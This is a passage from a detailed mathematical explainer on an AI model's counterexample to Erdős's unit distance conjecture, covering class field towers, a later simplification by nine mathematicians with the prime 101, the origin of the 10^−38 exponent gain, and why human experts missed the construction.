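Both the number of points and the number of partners per point are now under control in terms of f, and f can be eliminated. Since n ≤ e^(Bf), f is at least log n/B, and so

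u(n) ≥ ½·n·e^(γf/2) ≥ ½·n^(1 + γ/(2B)).

Giving up half of the gain absorbs the factor ½ once n is large. This leaves u(n) ≥ n^(1 + δ) with

δ = γ/(4B).

A set of n points has at most n² ordered pairs, and this one has at least n·e^(γf/2), so n is at least e^(γf/2). As the degree f grows, n therefore goes to infinity, which gives infinitely many counterexamples with the same δ.

### Step 3: fields of growing degree with the same split primes

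The argument so far assumes a sequence of totally real fields L with f going to infinity. The same t primes, all congruent to 1 mod 4, must split completely in every L. A single constant H must also satisfy h(K) ≤ H^f for every K, and t log 2 must exceed log H.

The main threat to the proof is that the class number could be too large. A theorem of Minkowski bounds it using the *discriminant*, a whole number attached to each field that measures how thinly the field's integers are spread when they form a lattice. By the theorem, every class contains an ideal of fairly small norm, so counting the ideals of small norm gives an upper bound on the number of classes. The *root discriminant* is the absolute value of the discriminant raised to the power 1/degree. If the root discriminant stays bounded, h(K) is at most exponential in the degree, and log H is at most a constant times the logarithm of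 the root discriminant.

Most obvious ways of enlarging a field make its root discriminant grow. One is to add the square roots of more and more primes. *A digestion of unit distance constructions* explains that this still gives more unit distances than Erdős's grid, but only n^(1 + c/log log log n), whose exponent tends to 1. An extension keeps the root discriminant constant exactly when it is *unramified*, meaning that no prime ideal of the smaller field has a repeated factor in the larger one. The Gaussian integers fail this test because 2 = −i(1 + i)², where the factor 1 + i appears twice.

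**The base field.** The model starts from ℓ primes congruent to 1 mod 3 (7, 13, 19, 31, ...). Each prime has its own cyclic cubic field, which has degree 3 and three symmetries, and in which only that prime ramifies. The number 2cos(2π/7), a root of x³ + x² − 2x − 1, generates the field for 7. Combining all ℓ cubic fields gives a field M of degree 3^ℓ. M also contains a cubic field F in which all ℓ primes ramify.

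The discriminant of F is the square of the product of the ℓ primes, so the logarithm of F's root discriminant is two-thirds of the sum of the primes' logarithms, which is O(ℓ log ℓ). M, which has degree 3^(ℓ−1) over F, has the same root discriminant as F and is therefore unramified over F.

**The tower.** The proof next uses all the unramified extensions of F whose symmetry groups have 3-power order. Let G be the symmetry group, or Galois group, of all these extensions together. If G is infinite, it has larger and larger finite quotients, which correspond to an infinite class field tower above F. Every field in this tower has the same root discriminant.

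Using Galois groups of 3-power order also keeps every field in the tower totally real. If a field stopped being totally real, complex conjugation would give its Galois group an element of order 2, which a group of 3-power order cannot have. Adding i to the fields at the end no more than doubles the root discriminant. In the final response, the remark that the choice of 3 "avoids all dyadic infinite-prime issues" refers to the extra care that towers based on 2 need at this point.

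**Why the tower never ends.** One can describe a group by *generators*, elements from which all the others come by multiplication, and *relations*, equations that the generators satisfy. Let d and r be the smallest numbers of generators and relations that suffice for G. The Golod–Shafarevich theorem states that a nontrivial finite group of prime-power order always has r > d²/4. A group of this type with at most d²/4 relations must therefore be infinite. (G belongs to the slightly larger family of pro-3 groups, which are built from finite groups of 3-power order.)

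A simple example makes the quadratic threshold plausible. Making d generators commute with one another takes d(d − 1)/2 relations, and giving each of them order 3 takes d more. For d = 10, that makes 55 relations, above the threshold of 25. Some finite groups with 10 generators need fewer relations, but the theorem guarantees that all of them need more than 25.

The group G has many generators and few relations. Because M is unramified over F, G has at least ℓ − 1 generators. A theorem of Shafarevich limits the number of relations. For a totally real cubic field, r ≤ d + C₀, where r is the number of relations, d is the number of generators, and C₀ is a constant. With d = 1,000, G has about 1,000 relations, far below the threshold of 250,000, so the tower is infinite.

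The model uses that room to make the t primes split. Each prime ideal of F has a *Frobenius element* in G (strictly, a family of closely related elements), which records how the ideal factorises in extensions of F. In an unramified extension, the ideal splits completely exactly when this element is trivial. The model can therefore force the ideal to split by adding the relation "this Frobenius element equals 1" and passing to the resulting smaller group. An ordinary prime q that splits completely in F has three prime ideals there, so it needs three relations.

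A new relation might also remove a generator, which would lower the threshold d²/4 as the number of relations rises. To prevent this, the proof uses only primes whose Frobenius elements lie in the *Frattini subgroup*. This subgroup consists of the elements of G that can be dropped from any list of generators, so setting them equal to 1 leaves d unchanged. Chebotarev's density theorem, which describes how often primes factorise in each possible way, guarantees infinitely many primes q that split completely in F, have Frobenius elements in the Frattini subgroup and are congruent to 1 mod 4.

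With t such primes, the new group has at most d + C₀ + 3t relations. The final response takes t to be d²/100, rounded down, so the primes add at most 0.03d² relations, and for large d the total stays well below 0.25d². For d = 1,000, the total is about 31,000, far below 250,000. OpenAI's exposition uses (ℓ − 1)²/100 instead, which makes the dependence on ℓ explicit. This value is no larger, because d is at least ℓ − 1. In both versions, the group remains infinite and the t primes split completely in every field of the tower.

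### Why the split primes win

If ℓ primes are allowed to ramify, the number t of primes that can be forced to split grows like ℓ², while log H is O(ℓ log ℓ). So t log 2 exceeds log H once ℓ is large enough, and γ is positive.

Neither version of the model's proof specifies how large ℓ must be, but a bound that Alon and colleagues quote for their own proof gives an idea. The class number of a field of degree at least 4 is at most its absolute discriminant. With this bound, log H is at most 2 log 2 plus four-thirds of the sum of the logarithms of the ℓ primes.

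| Ramified primes ℓ | Split primes t | t log 2 | log H (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9,980 | 6,918 | 11,500 |
| 2,000 | 39,960 | 27,698 | 25,000 |
| 4,000 | 159,920 | 110,848 | 54,000 |

The two sides are equal at around ℓ = 1,800. The divisor 100 in the formula for t is larger than necessary, and a smaller one would lower this crossover point. But the theorem needs only some ℓ that works, so there was no need to reduce the divisor.

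The proof must fix its constants in order, and all of them before it starts moving up the tower. It fixes ℓ first, which determines F, t and H and makes γ positive. It then fixes the primes q₁, …, q_t and their product Q, then the radius R, and then B and δ. If any of these constants depended on the level reached, δ could shrink towards 0 at higher levels, and the result would be no stronger than the one from Erdős's grid.

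The same order is why the proof gives no value for δ. Chebotarev's theorem supplies primes of the right kind but, as the proof uses it, gives no bound on their size. These primes are rare because they must split completely in a field of degree at least 2·3^ℓ. For ℓ = 2,000, fewer than one prime in 10^954 qualifies, and the proof needs nearly 40,000 of them. Their product Q enters the formula for δ through B, which is in the denominator. Sawin writes that one could work out an explicit δ from the model's argument but that it would likely be very small.

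### Which steps rest on quoted theorems

The final response proves the parts that are specific to unit distances and relies on standard number theory for the fields. It opens with "a standard form of the Golod-Shafarevich argument with prescribed splitting", without citing anyone. OpenAI's exposition adds the references and identifies the tower construction as a special case of a method by Farshid Hajir and Christian Maire.

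| Step | What the final response proves | What it takes from the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers of absolute value 1 | The pigeonhole argument, distinctness and the bound on denominators | Unique factorisation of ideals |
| Points in the plane | Averaging, injective projection, packing and the formula for δ | Basic facts about lattices and norms |
| Class-number bound | A short derivation | Minkowski's theorem and an estimate for the number of ideals of given norm |
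| M is unramified over F | The comparison of discriminants | The conductor–discriminant formula |
| The group stays infinite | The count of generators and relations | Golod–Shafarevich, Shafarevich's relation bound and the facts about the Frattini subgroup |
| Primes that can be made to split | The choice of conditions to impose | Chebotarev's density theorem |

The final response states the Golod–Shafarevich inequality slightly too broadly because it omits the word "nontrivial". The inequality fails for the one-element group, which has no generators and no relations, because it would require 0 > 0. OpenAI's exposition restores the word. The omission doesn't affect the proof, because the group used there has many generators.

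The two results about groups are the deepest the argument borrows. Aleph Prover's translation of OpenAI's paper into Lean assumes both the Golod–Shafarevich inequality and Shafarevich's relation bound, according to *Furthest Pair Requires Quadratic Time in Superconstant Dimension under SETH* (2026), a computer science paper that builds on it. Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues made a separate Lean version in *Beyond the Library* (2026) that also takes well-known theorems from earlier work as axioms.

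## How did the mathematicians simplify the proof?

The nine kept the outline of the model's proof. They still use CM fields, find many numbers of absolute value 1 with the pigeonhole principle, count lattice points in a high-dimensional window and project them to the plane. Their main change was to reduce the number of primes that must split completely in every field of the tower. The model's proof needs tens of thousands of these primes and requires weighing their number against the number of primes that ramify. The proof in Section 2 of Alon and colleagues needs only one, such as 101.

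| Part of the proof | Model's version | Version by the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Field at the bottom of the tower | A cubic field built from ℓ primes | The rational numbers |
| Order of the symmetry groups | Powers of 3 | Powers of 2 |
| Primes that ramify | ℓ primes, with ℓ large | Six, in the worked example |
| Primes that must split | About ℓ²/100 | One |
| Power to which each split prime occurs | 1 | About 7.6 × 10^17 in the example |
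| How one finds the split primes | Chebotarev's theorem | By hand |

### The geometry on its own

Lemma 2.1 separates the geometry from the number theory, so a reader can check it without knowing what a number field is. It concerns a lattice Λ in C^f, the space of lists of f complex numbers. Any two points of Λ must be at least 1/D apart in some coordinate, for a fixed D ≥ 1, and no two may agree in the coordinate that will become the plane. Two more constants describe the lattice:

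- u measures the supply of steps. Λ contains at least u^f points whose coordinates all have absolute value 1. (This u is unrelated to the function u(n).)
- v measures how sparse the lattice is. After magnification by D, which turns the distance 1/D into 1, one cell of the lattice has volume at most v^f.

The window is again a product of f discs of radius R, now with R at least 2. Averaging over all positions of the lattice shows that some position puts at least (π(R − 1)²D²/v)^f points in the smaller window of radius R − 1. A step moves each coordinate by a distance of 1, so every step from one of these points ends inside the window of radius R. Since R − 1 is at least R/2, the number of ordered pairs one step apart is at least

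(uπR²D²/4v)^f.

A packing argument like the model's shows that the window of radius R holds at most (9R²D²)^f points. If the first bracket is larger than the second, the pairs outnumber the points by a factor that grows exponentially with f. R and D cancel when one compares the brackets, which leaves the condition

u > 36v/π.

This is stricter than the model's geometry requires. In the same notation, the model's argument works for any u above 1, because it compares pairs and points at the same position of the lattice and takes R large. The nine estimate the two counts separately, one from below and the other from above, which loses a factor of 36v/π per coordinate. But they don't need to compute overlap areas, and R = 2 is large enough. The proof works despite this loss because Sawin's idea for the primes makes u as large as necessary.

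### One prime to a high power

The model's proof uses one ideal from each mirror-image pair, which gives two choices per pair. Lemma 2.2 uses k ideals from each pair, with repeats allowed, which gives k + 1 choices. For example, in Erdős's grid with spacing 1/5, each step of length 1 has squared length 25 = 5², measured in grid spacings, so it uses two factors of 5, each either 2 + i or 2 − i. The possible products are (2 + i)² = 3 + 4i, (2 + i)(2 − i) = 5 and (2 − i)² = 3 − 4i, and rotating them by quarter turns gives all 12 steps.

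In the Gaussian integers, repeating one prime gives fewer steps than using different primes. The k-th power of 5 gives 4(k + 1) steps, while a product of k different primes gives 4 × 2^k. But a prime that splits completely in a CM field of degree 2f gives f mirror-image pairs of prime ideals. The choices in different pairs are independent, so one prime to the power k gives (k + 1)^f ideals. For any fixed k, this number grows exponentially in f, and a larger k raises the base. Alon and colleagues credit Sawin with the idea of using a single prime, which he had after reading the model's proof.

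The rest of the lemma's proof follows the model. Of the (k + 1)^f ideals, at least (k + 1)^f/h(K) belong to the same ideal class, and each of these gives a different number of absolute value 1. If the prime is p, multiplying by D = p^(2k) clears all the denominators. The nine mathematicians state the lemma for any number field that complex conjugation maps to itself, but remark that it is useful only for CM fields. In a totally real field, every ideal is its own complex conjugate, so there are no pairs to choose from. In the remaining fields, there are infinitely many numbers with absolute value 1 in the chosen embedding, and the lemma doesn't limit their size in the other embeddings.

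The class number still has to be under control. For the bound that h(K) is at most the absolute discriminant of K, the nine cite a 1989 paper by Armand Borel and Gopal Prasad about discrete groups, and they thank ChatGPT for helping them find a convenient reference. If r is an upper limit for the root discriminants in the tower, then h(K) ≤ r^(2f), so u can be (k + 1)/r². The sparseness constant v is r/2. The condition u > 36v/π becomes

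k + 1 > 18r³/π.

Two of the three factors of r come from the class number and the third from the sparseness of the lattice.

The nine mathematicians' proof fixes the fields, and therefore r, before choosing the power k. Since k isn't a property of the fields, raising it doesn't change the discriminants, the class numbers or the relations in the Galois group, so the proof doesn't have to compare competing growth rates. In the model's proof, t, the number of split primes, can't be raised as freely, because a larger t eventually requires more ramified primes, which increase the class number.

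The theorem still holds with the large denominator D, because the condition on u doesn't involve D. But the large D reduces the exponent gain.

### Towers based on 2

Sawin says a suggestion from Victor Wang led to the switch from towers based on 3 to towers based on 2. The nine choose a finite set T of odd primes and consider all totally real fields in which only primes from T ramify and whose symmetry groups over the rational numbers have 2-power order.

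The root discriminant can change from one field to the next, unlike in the model's tower, but it stays bounded. In these fields, the multiplicity of any repeated factor of an odd prime p is a power of 2, so it is not divisible by p. Number theorists call such ramification *tame*, and it contributes a factor of less than p to the root discriminant. Every root discriminant in the tower is therefore less than the product of the primes in T, and adding i to a field at most doubles its root discriminant.

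This change removes a stage of the model's proof. The simplified proof does not need the cubic base field F, the larger field M, or the conductor–discriminant formula to show that M is unramified over F. Each prime that splits also requires only one relation over the rational numbers, compared with three over a cubic field.

The drawback is that a group of 2-power order can contain complex conjugation, so the fields don't stay real automatically. The nine add the requirement that they do, and cite Helmut Koch's textbook on Galois groups for the number of generators and relations under that requirement. They say in a footnote that it is unclear why the model preferred 3, and that there is a mention of "nuisances" with 2-towers in its working notes. Judging by the final response, the nuisance was keeping the fields real.

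### The example with 101

Alon and colleagues give one explicit example that is small enough to check by hand, with T = {3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17} and the split prime 101.

The generators of the Galois group correspond to independent square roots that one may add to the rational numbers without making any prime outside T ramify. The roots √5, √13 and √17 qualify. The roots √3, √7 and √11 don't, because 2 ramifies in Q(√a) for every odd square-free a that isn't congruent to 1 mod 4. The product of any two of 3, 7 and 11 is congruent to 1 mod 4, so √21 and √33 also qualify. (√77 meets the ramification condition too, but it isn't independent of these two, since it equals √21 × √33 / 3.) This gives five generators, and the corresponding field is Q(√5, √13, √17, √21, √33).

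The prime 101 must split completely in this field and in the larger field formed by adding i. An odd prime that doesn't divide a splits in Q(√a) exactly when a is congruent to a square modulo that prime. All six numbers are congruent to squares modulo 101.

| Number | Square to which it is congruent mod 101 |
|---|---|
| −1 | 10² = 100 = −1 + 101 |
| 5 | 45² = 2,025 = 5 + 20 × 101 |
| 13 | 35² = 1,225 = 13 + 12 × 101 |
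| 17 | 44² = 1,936 = 17 + 19 × 101 |
| 21 | 18² = 324 = 21 + 3 × 101 |
| 33 | 29² = 841 = 33 + 8 × 101 |

About one prime in 64 passes all six tests, and 101 is the smallest, so the example doesn't need Chebotarev's theorem.

Because 101 passes these tests, its Frobenius element lies in the Frattini subgroup, so setting that element equal to 1 doesn't remove a generator. It adds one relation, which raises the total from at most 5 to at most 6. This is still below the Golod–Shafarevich threshold of 5²/4 = 6.25, so the group is infinite, and the tower contains fields of arbitrarily large degree in which 101 splits completely. A second split prime would raise the count to 7, and the argument would fail.

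The bound on the root discriminants is r = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17 = 510,510, where the factor 2 allows for adding i. The condition on k is then

k + 1 > 18r³/π ≈ 7.6 × 10^17.

So the proof uses 101 raised to an exponent of about 762 quadrillion. The denominator D is 101 raised to twice that exponent and has about 3 quintillion digits.

### Where 10^−38 comes from

With R = 2, which is the best choice, Lemma 2.1 gives an exponent gain of

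log(uπ/36v) / log(36D²).

In the example, uπ/36v is k + 1 divided by the threshold 18r³/π. The threshold is about 762,316,628,416,213,961.33, and the nine take k + 1 to be the next whole number. The ratio therefore exceeds 1 by only 8.8 × 10^−19, and its logarithm is about the same. The denominator of the formula is about 4k log 101, or 1.41 × 10^19. Dividing the logarithm by this denominator gives 6.24 × 10^−38, which is the δ in the published exponent 1 + δ. With δ this small, n would need about 5 × 10^36 digits for n^δ to reach 2.

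The figure therefore depends on how far the threshold is below the next whole number. If its decimal part had been .99 instead of .33, the gain would have been about 67 times smaller. The nine needed only a positive gain, so they took the smallest k that works and had no reason to look for a better one.

A larger k gives a much larger gain. If k + 1 is s times the threshold, the gain is close to log s / (1.41 × 10^19 × s), which is largest when s = e ≈ 2.718. The gain is then about 2.6 × 10^−20, or about 4 × 10^17 times the published gain, with the same fields and the same prime. Returning to the model's geometry increases the gain further, because it requires only u > 1, so k + 1 has to exceed r² instead of 18r³/π.

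| Argument, always with T and 101 as above | k + 1 | Exponent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Lemma 2.1 with the smallest possible k | 7.6 × 10^17 | 6.24 × 10^−38 |
| Lemma 2.1 with the best k | 2.1 × 10^18 | 2.6 × 10^−20 |
| The model's geometry with the best k | 7.1 × 10^11 | 7.6 × 10^−14 |

The figure of 10^−38 comes from the simplified proof. OpenAI's paper gives no number for δ, and Sawin attributes δ ≈ 6 × 10^−38 to the team that simplified the argument. Some accounts treat the figure as the model's own result. In *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that GPT constructed a set with n^(1+ε) unit distances "for ε ~ 10^−38", which Sawin then improved.

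The figure isn't a good guide to the size of the model's δ. For ℓ = 2,000, if the split primes turn up roughly as early as their density suggests, each has around a thousand digits, and δ is of the order of 10^−6. This is only a heuristic estimate, and the theorems that guarantee such primes allow them to be much larger, so a proven value would be smaller. The estimate does show that the simplification reduces δ. The nine mathematicians' method is easier to check, but it uses the denominator much less efficiently, because a new prime doubles the number of choices per pair of ideals, while raising an old prime to the next power adds only one choice.

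### Why the nine call the model's choice "unnecessarily subtle"

After their own proof, the nine describe the model's version and call it "unnecessarily subtle", referring to the balancing of t against ℓ. Their Proposition 2.3 shows that this balancing is unnecessary even if one keeps the model's idea of using many different primes, each to the first power. It states that there is an infinite tower of totally real fields with bounded root discriminant in which *infinitely many* primes congruent to 1 mod 4 split completely. One can then fix the tower and take as many split primes as one likes.

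With the same six ramified primes, 60 split primes would be enough. They give 2^60 ≈ 1.15 × 10^18 choices for each unit of degree, which exceeds the threshold of 7.6 × 10^17. Using 59 would give slightly too few. The model's own formula for t, with the class-number bound that the nine mathematicians use, requires about 1,800 ramified primes and more than 30,000 split primes.

It seems odd that infinitely many primes can split in a tower where the simple count of relations leaves room for only one. The explanation is that some relations restrict a group less than others. Inside the Frattini subgroup there is a descending chain of smaller subgroups, and the *depth* of a relation records how far down the chain it lies. In a refined form of the Golod–Shafarevich theorem, a group with d generators is infinite if some number x between 0 and 1 makes

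1 − dx + (the sum of x^m over all relations, where m is the relation's depth)

negative. If every relation has depth 2, this gives almost exactly the earlier rule with d²/4. The group in the example has d = 5 and, before any prime has to split, at most five relations of depth 2 or more. For x = 1/2 the expression is at most 1 − 5/2 + 5/4 = −1/4. Now make infinitely many primes split, with Frobenius elements at depths 4, 5, 6 and so on. They add 1/16 + 1/32 + 1/64 + … = 1/8, and the total is still negative.

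Chebotarev's theorem supplies a prime for each depth. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna proved a result of this kind in 2021, and the nine mathematicians adapt it. To make every prime congruent to 1 mod 4, they apply Chebotarev's theorem at each stage to the current field with i added. The nine describe the model's argument as a weaker version that cuts out relations only at a fixed finite depth. In the model's version, every added relation counts in full, which is why t could not grow faster than ℓ².

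The model's choice is valid, but the criticism is that it uses more than the proof needs. The nine mathematicians' main proof doesn't need Proposition 2.3 either, because one split prime is enough.

### In what sense the new proof is shorter

The new proof takes up about four pages, and the model's final response a little under three. Those four pages also include a discussion of the model's version and Proposition 2.3, which isn't needed to prove the theorem. OpenAI's exposition is much longer, with about eight pages on the same argument and a two-page appendix of background. Sawin says his sharper version is about as long as OpenAI's write-up.

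The three texts also require different levels of background. The final response is written for specialists and uses pro-p groups, the conductor–discriminant formula and Shafarevich's estimate in quick succession. OpenAI's exposition is the most accessible, since its appendix defines number fields, splitting, ramification and Frobenius elements and cites textbooks for the standard theorems. Wang estimates that the version by the nine mathematicians requires a first or second semester of graduate algebraic number theory. That estimate is slightly low, because a reader at that level would probably have to take the two theorems about generators and relations on trust.

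The new proof is simpler mainly because it leaves the reader less to verify. The model's proof uses a family of cubic fields, a comparison of discriminants, primes that nobody can exhibit and an estimate that holds only for sufficiently large ℓ. The new proof uses six congruences modulo 101, the inequality 6 ≤ 25/4 and two lemmas whose proofs together take about half a page.

### Earlier uses of the same ideas

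The nine mathematicians trace most of the proof's ingredients to earlier papers, which is why Melanie Wood complained about missing citations. The earlier authors used the same tools for different purposes.

The pigeonhole argument resembles one that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh published in 2007, following a suggestion by Philippe Michel and Kannan Soundararajan. Ellenberg and Venkatesh were bounding the *ℓ-torsion* of the class group, the classes that become trivial when raised to the power ℓ. (This ℓ is unrelated to the model's count of primes.) If the ℓ-th powers of two small split prime ideals lay in the same class, their ratio would give a number in the field with a small denominator and small absolute values. When these are small enough, a field of large discriminant cannot contain such a number, so the powers must lie in different classes, which limits the torsion. Ellenberg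 and Venkatesh needed only one number, and the exact size of its denominator mattered, whereas the unit distance proof needs exponentially many numbers but works even if the denominator is enormous.

The method for making primes split without ending the tower comes from Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, who call it cutting. They study the towers themselves. The model uses one tower to produce lattices for a problem about points in the plane, and it relies on only part of their results.

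People had also made lattices from such towers before. In 1986 Hendrik Lenstra used infinite class field towers to construct error-correcting codes, which are sets of strings that differ enough for a receiver to repair transmission errors. A year later Simon Litsyn and Michael Tsfasman used them to pack spheres in spaces of many dimensions. A bounded root discriminant helps there because it keeps the lattice dense as the dimension grows, and in Lemma 2.1 it keeps v constant for the same reason. But sphere packing and coding are already high-dimensional problems, so a high-dimensional lattice is a natural place to look, whereas the unit distance problem is about the plane, and its proof discards all but one coordinate at the end. A good packing also has to keep lattice points apart, while the unit distance proof looks for lattice points with absolute value 1 in every coordinate.

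Mathematicians had counted numbers of absolute value 1 before, but in a fixed CM field. Alon and colleagues name the growing degree as a novel ingredient of the model's argument and call their two lemmas "the key novelty". Lemma 2.2 closely follows Ellenberg and Venkatesh, so its novelty is mostly in what it is used for. Having exponentially many numbers of absolute value 1 is useful because, by Lemma 2.1, they produce unit distances in the plane in a lattice that stays dense as the degree grows.

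## Why had mathematicians not found the construction themselves?

The ingredients of the disproof were all in print by 2021, and most were much older. Someone who knew which ones to combine could have written the four-page version years ago. In Alon and colleagues, several of the nine try to explain why nobody did, and they disagree about how hard the missing step was.

### Bloom's four conditions

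Thomas Bloom thinks that several unlikely things had to coincide. A good mathematician had to

1. spend a lot of time on the unit distance problem;
2. try seriously to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős kept saying that he believed it;
3. expect other number fields to improve on the Gaussian integers, and work on them at length;
4. know enough class field theory, the theory behind the towers, to see that existing theorems provide suitable fields.

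The nine are a small sample, but they show how rarely one person meets all four conditions. Melanie Wood and Arul Shankar know the number theory but had never heard of the problem. Tim Gowers had thought about it a little, but it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. Jacob Tsimerman comes closest. He had the right training and looked for a counterexample in number fields, but only "briefly".

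Daniel Litt suggests that people in the field may have fixed on a wrong belief about the answer, or that the solution may have needed ideas from an area most of them didn't know. He says both explanations should make mathematicians uncomfortable, because they imply that specialisation has led them to miss some good work. He compares the case with Zeev Dvir's proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture, which both settled well-known problems with short, clever arguments.

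According to these accounts, mathematicians missed the construction mainly because those with the right expertise weren't exploring the approach that led to it. In addition, Will Sawin and Tsimerman argue that anyone who had explored it would have found good reasons to give up.

### Sawin's calculation with a fixed field

The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick another CM field, use all its integers with absolute value at most R in every embedding, and let R grow while the field stays fixed. Sawin shows that this gives Erdős's bound again, whichever field one picks.

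Let L be the totally real field inside K, and f its degree. As in the original grid, the steps can be integers of K that all have the same squared length α in L, and one rescales at the end. To get many steps, one chooses an α whose ideal is a product of s different prime ideals of L, each of which splits in K into a pair of conjugate prime ideals. Picking one ideal from each pair gives 2^s combinations. Because K is fixed, its class group and units change the number of steps only by a bounded factor.

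The number of points n depends on the *norm* of each prime ideal, which is the number of possible remainders on division by it. The product of the values of α in all f embeddings equals the product of the s norms. The window must be large enough to hold steps of squared length α, so R^(2f) must be about as large as this product. Since n is proportional to R^(2f), it is proportional to the product of the norms.

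The cheapest choice is therefore to use every suitable prime ideal with norm below some limit X. The prime number theorem has a version for prime ideals, and it gives about X/log X of them with norm below X in *every* number field. About half of these split in K, and most have norms whose logarithm is close to log X. So

s ≈ X/(2 log X) and log n ≈ s log X ≈ X/2.

(Sawin's comment gives the product of the norms as about e^X. Since only half the prime ideals are in the product, it should be e^(X/2), but this affects only a constant.) It follows that log X is about log log n and s is about log n/log log n, and the number of steps is

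2^s ≈ n^(log 2/log log n).

The degree f, the discriminant and the class number no longer appear. For K = Q(i), this is the count from 1946.

The degree cancels. For example, the field Q(√2, i) has twice the degree of the Gaussian field Q(i), but both have class number 1.

| | Q(i) | Q(√2, i) |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | 2 | 4 |
| Suitable prime ideals with norm below 1,000 | 80 | 80 |
| Product of their norms | about 10^200 | about 10^200 |
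| Combinations | 2^80 | 2^80 |

The 80 in Q(i) come from the ordinary primes below 1,000 that are congruent to 1 mod 4. In Q(√2, i), only 37 primes below 1,000 split completely, but each counts twice, which makes 74. The primes 3, 5, 11, 13, 19 and 29 add one each, with norm p² instead of p, bringing the total to 80 as well. The exact tie is a coincidence, but the counts stay close, at 609 and 603 for norms below 10,000. In a field of higher degree, each prime that splits completely counts more times, but proportionally fewer primes do so.

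Sawin also considers whether some fields do slightly better than others in the smaller terms of the estimate. For large X, the largest of these terms come from the zeros of the field's zeta function and have size about X^(1/2), which is more than the class number contributes. They oscillate, so each field is a little better than average at some values of X and a little worse at others. A mathematician who did this calculation would have had no reason to prefer one field to another, let alone to try a sequence of fields.

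The calculation is correct, but it applies to a fixed field as X grows. If the field grows while X is fixed, the prime ideal theorem gives no useful bound on the number of prime ideals with norm below X. For example, the tower in which 101 splits completely contains a totally real field of degree 1,024. In that field, 101 has 1,024 prime factors of norm 101, all of them suitable, while the estimate X/(2 log X) gives about 11 for X = 101. The theorem still holds in this field, but the estimate becomes accurate only for much larger X. The class number also can't be treated as a constant when the field grows, so anyone who let the degree increase would have had a new problem to solve before seeing any benefit.

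### Tsimerman's attempt

Tsimerman tried to build a counterexample at the suggestion of the mathematician Boris Alexeev. He planned to vary the number field while keeping its degree bounded, but he made no progress.

The rough count behind the model's construction also suggests why Tsimerman's plan, which did not let the degree of the field grow, could not keep a fixed gain in the exponent. If the degree is bounded, each ordinary prime supplies only a bounded number of prime ideals, so more steps eventually require larger primes, and the gain falls to 0 as it does in Q(i). To keep the gain fixed, the degree has to grow in proportion to the number of prime ideals used, and therefore to log n, as it does in the model's fields.

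He had thought of letting the degree grow, but writes that this is "a very scary dynamic and often doesn't work out". Part of the difficulty is that so many quantities can vary at once. One has to decide how large the primes and the window should be, whether to take products of many primes, and how much splitting to demand, since more splitting makes the fields harder to construct. The interactions between these choices are hard to intuit, and working through them takes a lot of time and usually fails. He calls the construction intimidating even for someone who knows the outcome.

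His caution was reasonable, as a related problem shows. Sawin tried to use the same fields to find sets with few *different* distances. This requires small primes that stay prime when i is added, because they rule out some numbers as squared lengths. Even if all the primes up to k could be made to do this, the gain for each unit of degree would be a factor of only about log k. For unit distances, the same number of helpful primes would give a factor of 2 each, or 2^(k/log k) in total. In both problems, forcing the primes to have the needed property requires about √(k/log k) ramified primes, which increase the discriminant by a factor roughly exponential in that number. A gain of 2^(k/log k) easily outweighs this increase, but a gain of log k does not. Sawin finds a similar obstacle for unit distances in three dimensions. Someone who had first tried fields of growing degree on either different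 distances or the three-dimensional problem would probably have concluded that the approach was a bad idea.

Tsimerman's experience also shows that Bloom's third condition is too weak. There are several ways to use other number fields, and the most natural ones fail, so a mathematician who believed these fields could help also had to persist with fields of growing degree after the first estimates looked bad.

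### How the model got past the same obstacles

Shankar read the model's chain of thought with this question in mind. He reports that the model spent a significant majority of it trying to construct a counterexample. He says it ran through many ideas quickly, then became methodical after a paragraph beginning "Suppose optimistically that". He takes this as a sign of some mixture of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a tendency to attempt constructions.

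The rewritten version that OpenAI published supports most of this, with some qualifications. The paragraph is on page 39 of 125, and before it the model alternates between attempting a proof and looking for a counterexample. It repeatedly returns to upper bounds, using crossing arguments, rigidity of frameworks, short cycles and the polynomial method, and each time stops near the known exponent of 4/3. It strongly favors a counterexample only after it has a promising one.

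The crucial idea had also come up well before page 39.

| Pages | What the model does |
|---|---|
| 8–9 | Considers a fixed prime that splits completely in fields of growing degree, then gives up because it expects the generators of the ideals to be too large |
| 13–20 | Tries units instead of split primes, but cannot show that enough small units exist |
| 28 | Finds that the degree "cancels from the main ratio", returns to a fixed split prime and drops it again over the size of the generators |
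| 38 | Finds once more that the degree cancels |
| 39 | Notices that α/c(α) has absolute value 1 in every embedding, however large α is, and assumes "optimistically" that the prime ideals are principal |
| 41 | Decides, wrongly, that two ideals in the same class are not enough |
| 49 | Corrects this by dividing the generator by its conjugate |
| 58 | Still worries that the class number might cancel the whole gain |

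On page 9 the model gives up on letting the degree grow for the kind of reason that Tsimerman gives, an expected loss that it can't calculate. On pages 28 and 38 it runs into the cancellation that Sawin describes. The change by page 39 comes from a small observation, that dividing a generator by its conjugate makes the generator's size irrelevant. "Methodical" is a fair description of the next twenty pages or so, though they include mistakes and doubts. The model makes a mistake about ideal classes and fixes it, and it has to work out more than once that the field must come before the split primes.

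One of the abandoned routes was also more promising than it looked. The model had estimated that suitable units could provide about exp(d log log d) steps in a field of degree d, enough to refute the sharper form of the conjecture, but it could not control the *regulator*, a number that measures how thinly spread the units are. A construction published by Anthropic gets a count of the same order from units, and uses results of Louboutin and Zimmert to bound the regulator. *A digestion of unit distance constructions*, by Terence Tao, compares the two kinds of construction within a common framework. So more than one construction works once the degree is allowed to grow, and the hard part may have been working on that case long enough to find one.

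This fits Tsimerman's suggestion that AI systems have an advantage because they can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" without being overwhelmed. Bloom similarly credits the model with superhuman patience and knowledge of a vast amount of technical machinery. A person who had dropped the same idea twice in an afternoon might well not have tried it a third time.

The notes are weaker evidence for Shankar's point about the model's disposition. OpenAI published the notes of a successful attempt, and since the conjecture is false, an attempt could succeed only by finding a counterexample. Understanding AI estimates that at best about half of the attempts succeeded, and in the others the model might have spent far more effort trying to prove the conjecture. The rewriting also makes the number of pages on a topic a poor measure of how much work the model did on it.

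### Would the same experts have found it?

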